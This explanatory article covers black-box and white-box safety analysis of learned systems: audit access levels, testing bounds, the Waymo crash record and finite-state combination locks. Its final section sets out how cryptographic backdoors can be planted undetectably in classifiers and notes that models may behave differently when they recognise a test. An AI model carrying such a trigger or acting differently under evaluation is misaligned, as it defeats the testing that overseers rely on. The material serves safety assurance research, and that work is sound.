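# Black-box and white-box analysis of learned systems for safety assurance

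## What black-box analysis, white-box analysis and a safety argument are

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers set by a training process, rather than from rules that someone wrote by hand. Image classifiers, game-playing agents and large language models such as Claude and GPT are all learned systems. In black-box analysis, people assess the safety of such a system by choosing inputs and watching the outputs. In white-box analysis, they read, alter or further train the numbers inside it. Both can provide evidence for a safety argument, which is a structured case that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

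### Weights, activations and gradients

A trained system is a mathematical function, y = f(x; w), where x is the input, y is the output, and w is the list of weights, the numbers that training adjusted. For a language model, x is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and y is a probability for each possible next token. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. For an agent in a maze, x is what the agent has observed so far and y is its next move.

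A neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between x and y. For example, suppose a unit has inputs 3 and 1, with weights 2 and −1. It computes 2×3 + (−1)×1 = 5 and passes the result on if it is positive, so its activation is 5. Each new input changes the activations but not the weights.

A gradient lists how fast a chosen result would change with each of the numbers behind it. If raising the first weight from 2 to 2.1 raises the activation from 5 to 5.3, the gradient with respect to that weight is 3. Training computes the gradient of the system's error with respect to the weights and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. An analyst can instead compute the gradient with respect to the input to find which small changes to it would push the system towards a failure.

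Nobody writes down the rule that the trained weights implement, so the analyst has to infer it. Behaviour is weaker evidence of that rule than one might expect.

### Same outputs, different rules

*The Art of Software Testing*, a textbook Glenford Myers first published in 1979, uses the example of a small program that takes three side lengths and classifies the triangle as equilateral, isosceles or scalene. Suppose there are two versions of this program, identical except that one has an extra line that makes it print "scalene" for 3842, 3842, 3842. A tester who tries ten thousand other triangles will see identical outputs from both versions, but anyone who reads the code will find the extra line in a minute or so.

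Learned systems can end up in the same position without anyone planting the extra line. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) trained two agents to fetch a reward pill from one arm of a T-shaped maze. Agent A trained only in mazes where the type of floor, grass or sand, indicated which arm held the pill. Agent B trained on every combination of floor and arm. In mazes like agent A's, the two looked equally competent, and each went left for a left-hand pill with probability 0.996. When the experimenters moved the pill independently of the floor, agent B still went left for a left-hand pill with probability 0.996, but agent A did so with probability 0.536 because it had learned to follow the floor.

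The experimenters discovered this without examining either agent's internals. They first had to suspect that the floor mattered, and then they needed an input for which the two candidate rules predicted different behavior. Déletang and colleagues concede that forming the suspicion can be much harder than testing it.

### Where the terms come from

"Black box" comes from electrical engineering. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) described an engineer who receives a sealed box with terminals, may apply any voltage to the input, and has to deduce what he can about the contents. Sometimes the problem was literal, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight broke down and somebody had to decide without opening it whether to send it for repair or scrap it. Ashby concluded that whatever anyone can learn about the box is a re-coding of the record of its inputs and outputs over time. That record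 does not determine the wiring, and Ashby cited Claude Shannon's result that indefinitely many relay networks can produce any given behaviour. He also described two devices, one made of a spring and a heavy wheel and the other an electrical circuit, that no series of tests, even an infinite one, could tell apart once someone covers their middles.

Ashby's two machines differ more deeply than the two triangle programs, but they are usually less of a safety problem. They agree on every possible input, so a user has little reason to care which one is in the box, at least until somebody modifies it. The triangle programs agree only on the inputs that somebody tried, and most of the worry about learned systems is likewise about inputs that nobody has tried.

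Wiener defined both terms in a footnote to the 1961 second edition of *Cybernetics*. A black box was an apparatus that performs a definite operation on its input but whose structure we may not know. A white box was a network that an engineer had built to a definite plan, to produce a chosen relation between input and output. Wiener's white box was therefore a separately designed system, rather than a black box whose structure had been revealed. He explained how a bank of white boxes, given the same random noise as a black box, could adjust itself until it behaved like the black box, though its internal structure might be "vastly different". Similarly, a simple, readable model fitted to a complicated system may match the system's behaviour without describing its internal structure.

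In software testing, "black-box" and "white-box" came to describe the source of test cases. Testers derive black-box tests from the program's specification alone and white-box tests from its internal logic. Neither kind of testing is complete. *The Art of Software Testing* describes a program of ten to twenty statements with about 100 trillion possible paths, and notes that even testing every path would not reveal that a routine sorts in the wrong order.

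### Levels of access

In work on AI audits, "black-box" and "white-box" describe the access an analyst has to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. In the table below, fine-tuning means further training on new examples.

| Access | What the analyst gets | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to submit chosen inputs and see the outputs | Test sets; attacks written by hand; automated searches that need no gradients; attacks developed on another model and tried on this one |
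| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities or certain activations | All of the above, plus searches that use the probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune | All of the above, plus gradient-based attacks, direct tampering with activations, study of internal mechanisms, and retraining to bring out dormant abilities |
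| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, deployment details, the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to the data or method behind it; aiming new tests at what the developer left untested |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three, so an auditor could have the training data without being able to query the model. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the weights through an interface but cannot copy them.

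One of their examples shows what the inside can add. Suppose an auditor fears that a language model tailors its answers to the user's politics. From outside, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. From inside, the auditor can train a small classifier, known as a probe, to tell from the model's activations whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If no probe can do it, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics at all, and that is better evidence than any number of clean transcripts. (It is only as good as the search for a probe, of course.)

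As of January 2026, external evaluators often had only black-box access, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). People disagree about how much more access evaluators should get.

The boundaries between levels of access are not sharp. In prefilling, for example, the analyst writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. Because a language model computes each token from all the text so far, including its own unfinished reply, prefilling is a choice of input and doesn't require access to the weights. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) therefore classifies it as a black-box method. Its auditors asked a model for its secret and began the model's answer with a refusal that went on to invite a guess. But prefilling still requires an interface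 that allows it. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) compared ways of getting models to reveal hidden objectives, and its experiments could use prefilling through Anthropic's interface but not through OpenAI's. By April 2026, newer Anthropic models didn't allow it either, according to the software firm Agno's changelog *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), which lists prefilling as unsupported for Claude 4.6 and later. An outside tester with an ordinary account can therefore have less than full black-box access.

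Researchers also classify fine-tuning differently. Casper and colleagues treat it as white-box. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and reserve white-box for those who can also rewrite the loss function, the formula for the error that training reduces. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) places custom fine-tuning outside the black-, grey- and white-box categories. The meaning of "grey-box" varies even more. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers incident investigation, it means having the deployment logs and prompts but no view of the model's internals. Readers of an audit report that gives only the colour can't tell exactly what access the auditors had, and Casper and colleagues ask auditors to state their access and methods.

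Access to a system's internals also differs from understanding them. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls a system a black box if its model is unknown or if it is "too complex to explicitly reason about". By that definition, a large network is still a black box to someone who has all its weights. White-box access lets an analyst attempt certain analyses, but whether they succeed has to be tested, and for the largest models the answer is often still unknown.

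### What a safety argument claims

Safety arguments, or safety cases, have long been used in dangerous industries. Britain formally introduced them for nuclear power in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and they later spread to fields such as cars and healthcare. Since 2024, developers of the most capable AI models have taken a lot of interest in them, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks.

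A safety argument consists of a claim about a system in a particular use and setting, evidence, and the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. People tend to leave out the reasoning. Feakins and colleagues object to one published AI template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack is supported directly by evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. Their broader complaint is that AI safety cases tend to rely on the developer having tested the finished product and found nothing wrong, whereas an aircraft engine is fit to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its design, with testing as one step among many. That standard is hard to meet for learned systems because no engineer chose the rule that the weights carry out.

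Evidence about a learned system can be behavioural or mechanistic, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses this distinction in its catalogue of evidence types. The value of either kind depends on the claim it is meant to support. Three claims sound alike but need quite different evidence.

The claim **"it did not fail in these tests"** is about the past. An accurate log supports it if someone defined failure before looking at the results. The claim requires no theory of how the system works, and it guarantees nothing about future behavior.

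**"It will rarely fail in use."** This is a prediction about a rate, and a rate only exists relative to some distribution of inputs. Engineers call the distribution that a system meets in real use its operational profile. Corso and colleagues write the quantity as an expectation,

P_fail = E[ 1{ f(x) ∉ ψ } ],

where x is a sequence of conditions drawn from a model of the environment, f(x) is now the course of events that follows, ψ is the safety requirement, and the bracket equals 1 when events violate the requirement and 0 when they do not. Estimating P_fail is a different job from what they call falsification, the hunt for a single failure. A hunter can look anywhere. Someone estimating a rate has to sample according to the profile, or correct for not having done so.

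Black-box testing can support a claim of this sort without any knowledge of the mechanism, but the claim holds only as long as the profile still applies. Agent A went to the wrong arm in roughly 1% of runs when the floor matched the pill, and in about half of runs when it did not. The same agent did worse because the mazes had changed. Statisticians call this distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was observed and those in which it is used.

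**"It will not pursue a harmful end in conditions nobody tested."** This claim has no profile to sample from. The conditions may arise only once, may not exist yet, or may be chosen by an adversary because no tester would think of them. Casper and colleagues state that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black box without additional assumptions. The argument therefore needs a premise that carries over from the tested cases to the untested ones. It might concern the system's internal mechanism, how training shaped it, or its goals. White-box analysis is the natural place to look for such a premise, though Casper and colleagues describe the thorough analysis of large networks as an open challenge. Well-chosen experiments from outside can also help, as the moved pill did.

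### Predicting a system by its goals

Someone who describes a system as "pursuing an end" is using a method of prediction that the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the intentional stance and set out at length in a 1987 book of that title. The method is to treat the system as a rational agent, work out which goals it probably has and what it ought to believe given its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those goals in light of those beliefs. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, which means predicting what a thing will do from its material make-up and the laws of physics, and the design stance, which means predicting it from what the thing's maker built it to do, as most people do with an alarm clock.

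Dennett's standard example was a chess computer. An opponent can predict its moves fairly well by assuming that it wants to win, knows the rules and sees the board, even though the opponent cannot track its voltages and has usually never seen its code. Dennett argued that this kind of predictive success justifies talk of beliefs and goals, whether or not the system has a distinct internal part that represents a goal.

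Describing a system by its goal and beliefs is useful for safety work because it yields a prediction for any situation one can describe, which a list of past outputs does not. Agent B is easy to describe this way, since it goes for the pill. Agent A is harder because two descriptions fit every run in the experiment. One is that it wants the pill and wrongly believes that the floor shows where the pill is. The other is that it has no interest in pills and heads for whichever arm the floor indicates. These descriptions lead to different predictions about what would happen if the agent had a chance to find out that the floor was misleading, because only an agent that wanted the pill would have a reason to change course. Researchers have since tried to make such descriptions exact, with formal measures of how far a system's behaviour is directed at any goal.

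## What a finite number of tests can show

Testers can run a system many times, count the failures and calculate how high the failure rate could still be. In some fields this has produced very good evidence that a system will rarely fail in use. But ruling out a rare failure takes an enormous number of tests, and if the system remembers earlier inputs, a failure can depend on a sequence of inputs that almost no amount of testing would include.

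### The bound from clean tests

Suppose a system fails on any given use with probability p, and a tester runs it n times without seeing a failure. If the runs are independent, the probability of that clean record was (1 − p)^n. For a large p, the clean record would have been a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to reject every value of p that gives a clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest value left satisfies

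(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so this is very close to 3/n once n reaches about 100. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. For a chatbot that answers a billion questions a day, that could mean up to about 300,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests alone can't show that. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and a single failure among them would raise the limit to about 1.6 in a million.

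The formula has no term for the size or complexity of the system, so a tester needs the same three million runs for a thermostat as for a network with a trillion weights, and doesn't have to understand either. For modest targets, few methods work better than testing.

### A billion hours without a failure

Civil aviation encountered this limit on testing decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the American requirement that civil airliners have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. The requirement exempted software faults, which they thought unreasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met the requirement would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, showing through testing that a system meets it would take three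 billion failure-free hours, or more than 300,000 years on one machine.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target ten times stricter, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or over a million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

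Butler and Finelli also examined two ways round the problem. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a trend to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to under 0.001 after the sixth. On that trend, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and the 23rd bug alone would take some 340,000 years to appear. Faults that often cause failures show up early, so the ones that remain seldom cause them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

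The other way around the limits of testing is redundancy. Separate teams write three versions of the program, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion. But people who write programs from the same specification tend to have trouble with the same parts of the problem. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Testing can't establish independence at the required level either, because joint failures are too rare to observe. If each version failed at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and joint failures occurred at 10⁻⁷ per hour, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure. The same doubt applies when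 a developer uses one language model to catch another's mistakes, especially if the two had similar training.

Fast testing helps when a system receives inputs rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops from over a million years to about 16 months. They set such systems aside because flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second. Language models are easier to test quickly, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that fast, cheap computers had made very long tests feasible. They now doubted instead whether the test set-up was trustworthy and whether the testers could tell a right output from a wrong one. Judging outputs correctly is a serious problem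 for a chatbot, because another model often does the grading. If the grader misses half the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

### How far prior evidence helps

People know something about a system before they test it. For example, its developers may have a good record, or someone may have studied its design. Littlewood and Strigini asked how much this knowledge could reduce the amount of testing needed. They used Bayesian statistics, which combines a belief held before the test with the test's results.

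They represented the prior belief about the failure rate by a gamma distribution with two parameters, a and b. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

R(t) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a.

If an observer starts out treating every failure rate as equally plausible, then a = 1 and b = 0, and the formula becomes t₀/(t₀ + t). This equals one half when t = t₀, so a thousand hours without failure justify only 50% confidence that the next thousand will also be free of failures.

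Suppose an engineer has tested a system for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million. One prior that gives this result has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. Under that prior, the chance was already 46% before the test, and the test raised it only to 50%, so almost all of the engineer's confidence came from the prior.

A developer's track record can't easily show that its next product will be safe enough. If a method has produced a sufficiently safe product n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion about the method, the probability that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes out of eight, there is still a one-in-ten chance that the ninth product falls short. This calculation assumes that the ninth product is the same kind as the others, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity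 between software projects. Similarity is also hard to judge when a new AI model differs from its predecessor in size, training and tools.

Their argument was about conventional software, but it also suggests a use for white-box analysis, because evidence about how a system works could justify a strong prior where test results can't. In 2011 they observed that work on avoiding or removing faults mostly supports a claim that a fault is absent, rather than a claim that it causes failures at some low rate. If an analyst is 99% sure on such grounds that a harmful mechanism is absent, testing only has to limit the risk from the 1% chance that it is present. The 99% confidence itself has to be justified. A proof over all inputs would be the strongest justification, if anyone could get one for the property that matters.

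Engineers can also design a system so that its software doesn't need to be as reliable. Under draft guidance for British nuclear power in the early 1990s, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate protective systems had to provide any further safety the plant needed. Supporting that failure rate takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is a feasible test. Littlewood and Strigini later objected to readers who treated such figures as a universal limit. The reliability that engineers can claim depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect about it.

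### What breaks the bound

The rule of three is valid only if the tests are independent, the inputs are drawn from the operational profile, and the system doesn't change afterwards. AI evaluations often violate all three conditions to some degree.

An evaluator might generate 10,000 prompts from 100 templates by swapping names and places. If the model's response depends mostly on the template, the evaluator has closer to 100 tests than 10,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate is nearer 3 in 100 than 3 in 10,000. Reports that give only the number of prompts can make the evidence look a hundred times stronger than it is.

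The profile is harder to get right. Littlewood and Strigini remark that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. The maze agent that followed the floor had the same problem on a small scale. With a public chatbot, the profile also shifts as people find new uses for it, and some users look for failures on purpose. A model that can recognise a test may also behave differently in one, so even faithful copies of real users' prompts may not reproduce real use.

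Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can increase a system's unreliability without limit, so the strict course after any fix is to restart the count of successful tests from zero. AI developers often retrain a system, rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to new tools within weeks of an evaluation. The failure rate can also change during a single run. Butler and Finelli assumed a constant rate and warned that if the rate varied, a tester would have to sample each stage of the mission separately. An agent that works on a task for two days may be more likely to fail on the second day than in the first ten minutes, and ten thousand ten-minute tests wouldn't reveal this.

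### Where counting works

Driverless cars provide the best current example of black-box evidence for a learned system. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its crash record. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected at the human rate. Chance might shift a count of 180 by about 15% either way, so it can't explain a gap of more than fivefold.

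This works because injury crashes are common enough to count. Human drivers in these cities have one about every 265,000 miles, so a large fleet soon accumulates enough of them to compare. It also works because the miles come from real use, with paying passengers and other drivers on the road, so no one had to guess the operational profile.

Estimating the human crash rate takes more judgement. Waymo weights the human figures towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer crashes. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes. Overall, it also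 found 68% fewer crashes of any kind that a person would normally report to the police, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate of these crashes was 4% higher than the human rate.

The same record provides much less evidence about rarer harms. Waymo had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with 58 expected at the human rate, which is still a clear result. For deaths alone, the company says it hasn't driven enough miles in its cities for a statistically significant comparison, and it reports no separate figure.

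Waymo also pools the miles driven by different software releases, because each release has too few to analyze separately. The 82% figure therefore describes a series of related systems over several years, and a new release has no miles yet. Waymo says the crash record doesn't establish whether a release is safe enough. It relies on a safety case completed before release to establish that, and uses the crash data as a later check on the process.

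The comparison covers only surface streets, since Waymo has limited freeway mileage, and none of the cities in it gets much snow. The 82% figure therefore can't support a claim about freeways or snowy roads, and more miles on the same streets wouldn't change that. Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a collision.

### Searching for rare failures on purpose

A tester who suspects where a system fails can test those cases directly instead of waiting for them to turn up. Suppose a driving system fails in half of its encounters with cyclists carrying ladders, and these make up 1 in 100,000 of all encounters. These failures would occur in 5 of every million encounters. Ten thousand ordinary tests would have only about a 10% chance of including one such cyclist.

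In a simulator, the tester can put a ladder-carrying cyclist in half of the 10,000 tests and see about 2,500 failures. To get back to a rate for real use, the tester gives each failure a weight:

weight = frequency of the situation in real use / frequency in the tests = 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002.

The weighted failures add up to 0.05, and dividing by 10,000 tests gives the correct rate of 5 in a million. This method, called importance sampling, can measure a rate that would take millions of tests with plain sampling, provided the tester knows how common the situation really is.

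The tester may not know in advance which situations matter. The survey by Corso and colleagues also covers adaptive methods, which start with ordinary runs, keep those that came closest to failure, generate more runs like them and repeat. For a car, the measure of closeness might be the smallest gap between the car and a pedestrian. After several rounds, most of the tests are collisions or near-collisions, and the tester can weight them in the same way.

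This adds an actual failure to study and a much more precise estimate for the kinds of failure that the search reaches, but it adds little for other kinds. Suppose the driving system also fails whenever a traffic light is out in fog, which happens in 1 of 20,000 encounters. Only 5,000 of the tests are still ordinary ones, and the chance that none of them includes that situation is more than 75%. The estimate would then be about a tenth of the true rate, with a misleadingly narrow margin of error.

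With grey-box access that reveals a language model's output probabilities, a tester can calculate the chance of a particular harmful reply by multiplying the probabilities of the reply's successive tokens. This works even if the chance is one in a billion and sampling would be very unlikely to produce the reply. The tester still has to think of the prompt and the reply.

Adaptive search depends on near misses. Some systems don't produce any.

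### The combination lock

The discussion so far has treated each use of the system as a separate event, but many systems have memory, so what they do now depends on what happened earlier. The simplest model of such a system is the finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of internal states. After each input, its output and next state depend only on that input and the current state. Yannakakis's *Testing, Optimization, and Games* gives the example of a telephone. Its states include "idle" and "dial tone", its inputs include lifting the receiver and pressing a digit, and its outputs include a dial tone and a loud beep.

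Edward Moore began the study of finite-state machines as black boxes in his 1956 paper *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*. In its thought experiments, an experimenter feeds inputs to an unknown machine, watches the outputs and tries to work out its state diagram. Moore also asked how to check whether a machine matches a given design. His worst case was a machine that works like a combination lock, with an output that changes only after one particular sequence of inputs.

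The lock has n states in a row. In each state except the last, one input moves it forward and every other input sends it back to the start. It misbehaves only in the last state. Getting there takes n − 1 correct inputs in succession, so with d possible inputs there are d^(n−1) combinations to try, or a million for ten possible inputs and seven states.

*Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) proves that no testing strategy can rule out a combination lock without trying every combination. Suppose a tester declares a harmless machine safe after trying only some of the combinations. If the machine had instead been a lock that opens only on an untried combination, every response in the test would have been the same, so the tester would have declared the lock safe too.

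The substitution also shows why a tester needs to know the maximum number of states. For any finite set of tests, a lock whose combination is longer than the longest test would pass them all. Without a limit on the number of states, no finite amount of testing can establish that a machine never misbehaves. Having a correct design to compare against makes testing easier, but if the real machine may have k more states than the design, Yannakakis gives a further factor of d^k, so with ten inputs each possible extra state multiplies the testing by ten.

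The seven-state lock has at most seventy arrows between states. Given the diagram, a computer can follow them all and find the bad state at once. The lock is a very clear case for white-box analysis, which needs at most seventy steps here compared with a million for black-box testing.

The rule of three gives a correct limit for the lock if real users press six keys at random. The lock then misbehaves once in a million uses, and three million random tests without a failure would support a limit of one in a million. But that rate depends on how people use the lock, and a person who knows the combination can make it misbehave every time.

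Peled and colleagues call these combination-lock machines "rather pathological, worst case examples". They cite results showing that for almost all machines with randomly chosen transitions and outputs, a test of moderate length will find an error if there is one. These results help a safety assessment only if the machine being tested resembles a random one. It may not if an attacker has planted a trigger, because the attacker would try to make the machine behave like a combination lock.

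### Learning the machine while testing it

Black-box checking, which Peled and colleagues proposed, builds a diagram of the unknown machine and uses it to decide what to test next. For example, the machine might be a train that takes the inputs "start", "stop" and "open" and must never open its doors while moving.

1. **Learn.** An algorithm tries some inputs and draws the smallest diagram that fits the responses. Suppose it has only pressed "open" at a standstill, and the doors opened. Its first diagram has one state, in which "open" always works.
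2. **Check.** A program called a model checker compares the diagram with the safety rule. According to this diagram, "start, open" would open the doors of a moving train.
3. **Test.** The tester tries "start, open" on the real train. If the doors open, the tester has found a real fault. Here they stay shut, so the diagram was wrong.
4. **Refine.** The algorithm adds a second state for "moving" and returns to the check.

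The new diagram obeys the rule, so the tester runs longer sequences to look for any difference between the diagram and the train. On "start, open, open", the doors open while the train is moving. The tester has found a real fault using a diagram with two states. If the tester had found no difference, testing would have continued until it covered every machine up to the assumed maximum size.

Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, tried the method on 77 machines that earlier researchers had derived from industrial controllers and from real Bluetooth, SSH and DTLS software, which devices use to communicate. Because the experimenters simulated the machines, they knew that these contained 310 violations of safety rules. The method found 304 of them at least once across fifty runs with different random choices, and 278 in an average run. Thirty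 of the machines were based on controllers from the chip-equipment maker ASML and came from the 2019 RERS competition for software-checking tools. The method detected 96% of the safety violations in that group.

Often a very rough diagram was enough to expose a violation. One RERS machine has 3,966 states, and diagrams with about 14 states exposed violations of 5 of its 17 rules. For the violations where a comparison was possible, black-box checking used on average 3% of the queries needed to learn the whole machine first. It also found all 48 selected violations, while testing from the safety rules alone found 32 with ten times the budget.

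The saving mostly disappears when the aim is to show that nothing is wrong. Checking all the rules on a machine, including those it obeyed, took on average 92% of the queries needed to learn the machine fully. That figure understates the work needed in practice, because the experimenters stopped searching for differences as soon as the diagram matched the true machine. Outside an experiment, nobody has the true machine to compare with, so there would be no clear point at which to stop searching.

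### What carries over to large neural networks

The lower bound applies fully to neural networks, because a network can behave like a combination lock. A language model's inputs are tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10³⁰ possible six-token combinations. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about thirty trillion years. A model reads only a limited amount of text at a time, so in theory its number of states has a maximum, but that maximum is far too large to help a tester.

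The easy white-box solution doesn't work for large models, because even with all the weights, nobody can list their states and follow the transitions between them. Any benefit from having the weights has to come from another method.

Neural networks often respond to similar inputs in similar ways, so a prompt that almost produces a harmful answer can lead an adaptive search to one that does. Failures with such near misses are much easier to find than failures without them. But a tester can't assume that every failure has near misses, so a system may still have a failure even if the search finds nothing.

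Black-box checking would need considerable adaptation to work on AI agents. Pellen and colleagues worked with machines that always give the same response to the same sequence of inputs and have at most a few thousand states, and they list randomness and richer data among the main challenges for the field. Their method already uses a translation layer between abstract inputs and concrete messages. In principle, a tester could do something similar for an AI agent, using abstract inputs such as "the user asks for a deletion" and "the user withdraws permission" to check a rule such as "never delete files without permission". But each abstract input stands for countless wordings, and the agent may respond differently to each of them, or to the same one twice. Any violation the test found would be real, however crude the diagram behind it, but a clean result would cover only the wordings that the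 translation layer produced.

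## Systems that behave differently on hidden triggers or when they recognise a test

More tests of the same kind don't help if the system behaves differently in real use. Someone who controls the training can build in a trigger, an input feature that switches on otherwise absent behaviour, and choose one that no test will include. A capable model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, even if nobody planned this.

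### A trigger that no tester can find

A combination lock hides its bad state from people who can only press keys, but anyone with the diagram can read off the combination. Cryptography can hide a trigger better than such a lock does. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can give any classifier a trigger that no efficient tester can find by querying it.

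In one example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The firm delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. The key lets the firm get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The firm could then sell this service to applicants.

The construction uses a digital signature, which works with two keys. The owner uses a secret key to produce a signature, a string of digits, for any message. Anyone with the public key can check whether a signature is valid for a message, but producing a valid signature without the secret key would take an infeasible amount of computing.

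1. It trains an ordinary classifier.
2. It adds a signature check that runs alongside the classifier and treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature.
3. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every honest application, the ordinary classifier decides.
4. If the signature is valid, the added mechanism overrides the classifier and sets the output.

Any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original must contain a valid signature, so finding the trigger is infeasible if forging a signature is. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but almost all modern cryptography depends on them. The theorem covers only efficient testers, whose computing time stays within a fixed power of the size of the problem, because a tester with unlimited time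 could try every signature.

If each message has one valid 256-bit signature, a random guess succeeds about once in 10⁷⁷ tries. As with the combination lock, the bank's tests would give the correct error rate only for honest applicants.

White-box access helps only partly here. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone reading the weights, so an analyst might notice it and remove it. But the analyst couldn't produce an input that triggers it, because the check contains only the public key. Seeing some of the firm's altered applications wouldn't help either, since each signature fits only its own message. Further training may not remove the check. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs and has a gradient of zero, so ordinary training steps leave it unchanged.

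### A backdoor that the weights do not reveal

Their second result defeats inspection of the weights as well, but only for some simple training methods. The main one, random Fourier features, produces a network with a single hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

The trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random, then adjusts only the weights wᵢ during training. The decision is the sign of the total.

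A dishonest trainer draws the random numbers gᵢ and bᵢ from a doctored source. They look random but contain a faint regular pattern along one secret direction. Adding a small key to any input shifts every cosine by half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos(θ), every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the decision. The trainer can tamper only with the random numbers and otherwise follow the prescribed method exactly, on the client's own data.

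To detect the backdoor, an analyst would have to tell the doctored numbers from truly random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an efficient way to do this would also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard. The analyst may fail even with all the weights and training data. Under a different hardness assumption, a similar construction works for one-layer networks whose units pass on only positive values.

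This second backdoor is easier to steal than the first. Anyone who sees an application before and after the alteration can subtract one version from the other, recover the key and use it on any other application.

A client can also defend against a hidden trigger without detecting it. If the client supplies the random numbers and checks that the trainer used them, the trainer has nothing left to tamper with. But this doesn't help a client who relies on the trainer's expertise and couldn't specify the training method. Another defence is to run the model on several randomly noised copies of each input and average the answers, so that small alterations have little effect. But a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that uses a larger alteration.

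### What the theorems imply for ordinarily trained models

The query theorem applies to classifiers of any size, so a buyer who distrusts the supplier can't rule out a backdoor by testing alone. The theorem is much less relevant to a developer who is worried about its own model and controls the whole training process. The construction requires someone to generate a key and build in the check, and the theorem gives no reason to expect honest training to produce either.

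The result about weights is narrower because it covers one-layer networks whose first layer keeps the weights the trainer initially sampled, whereas developers of language models adjust the weights of many layers by gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the result rules out a detector that works on every possible network, but it doesn't show that white-box analysis of a language model must fail.

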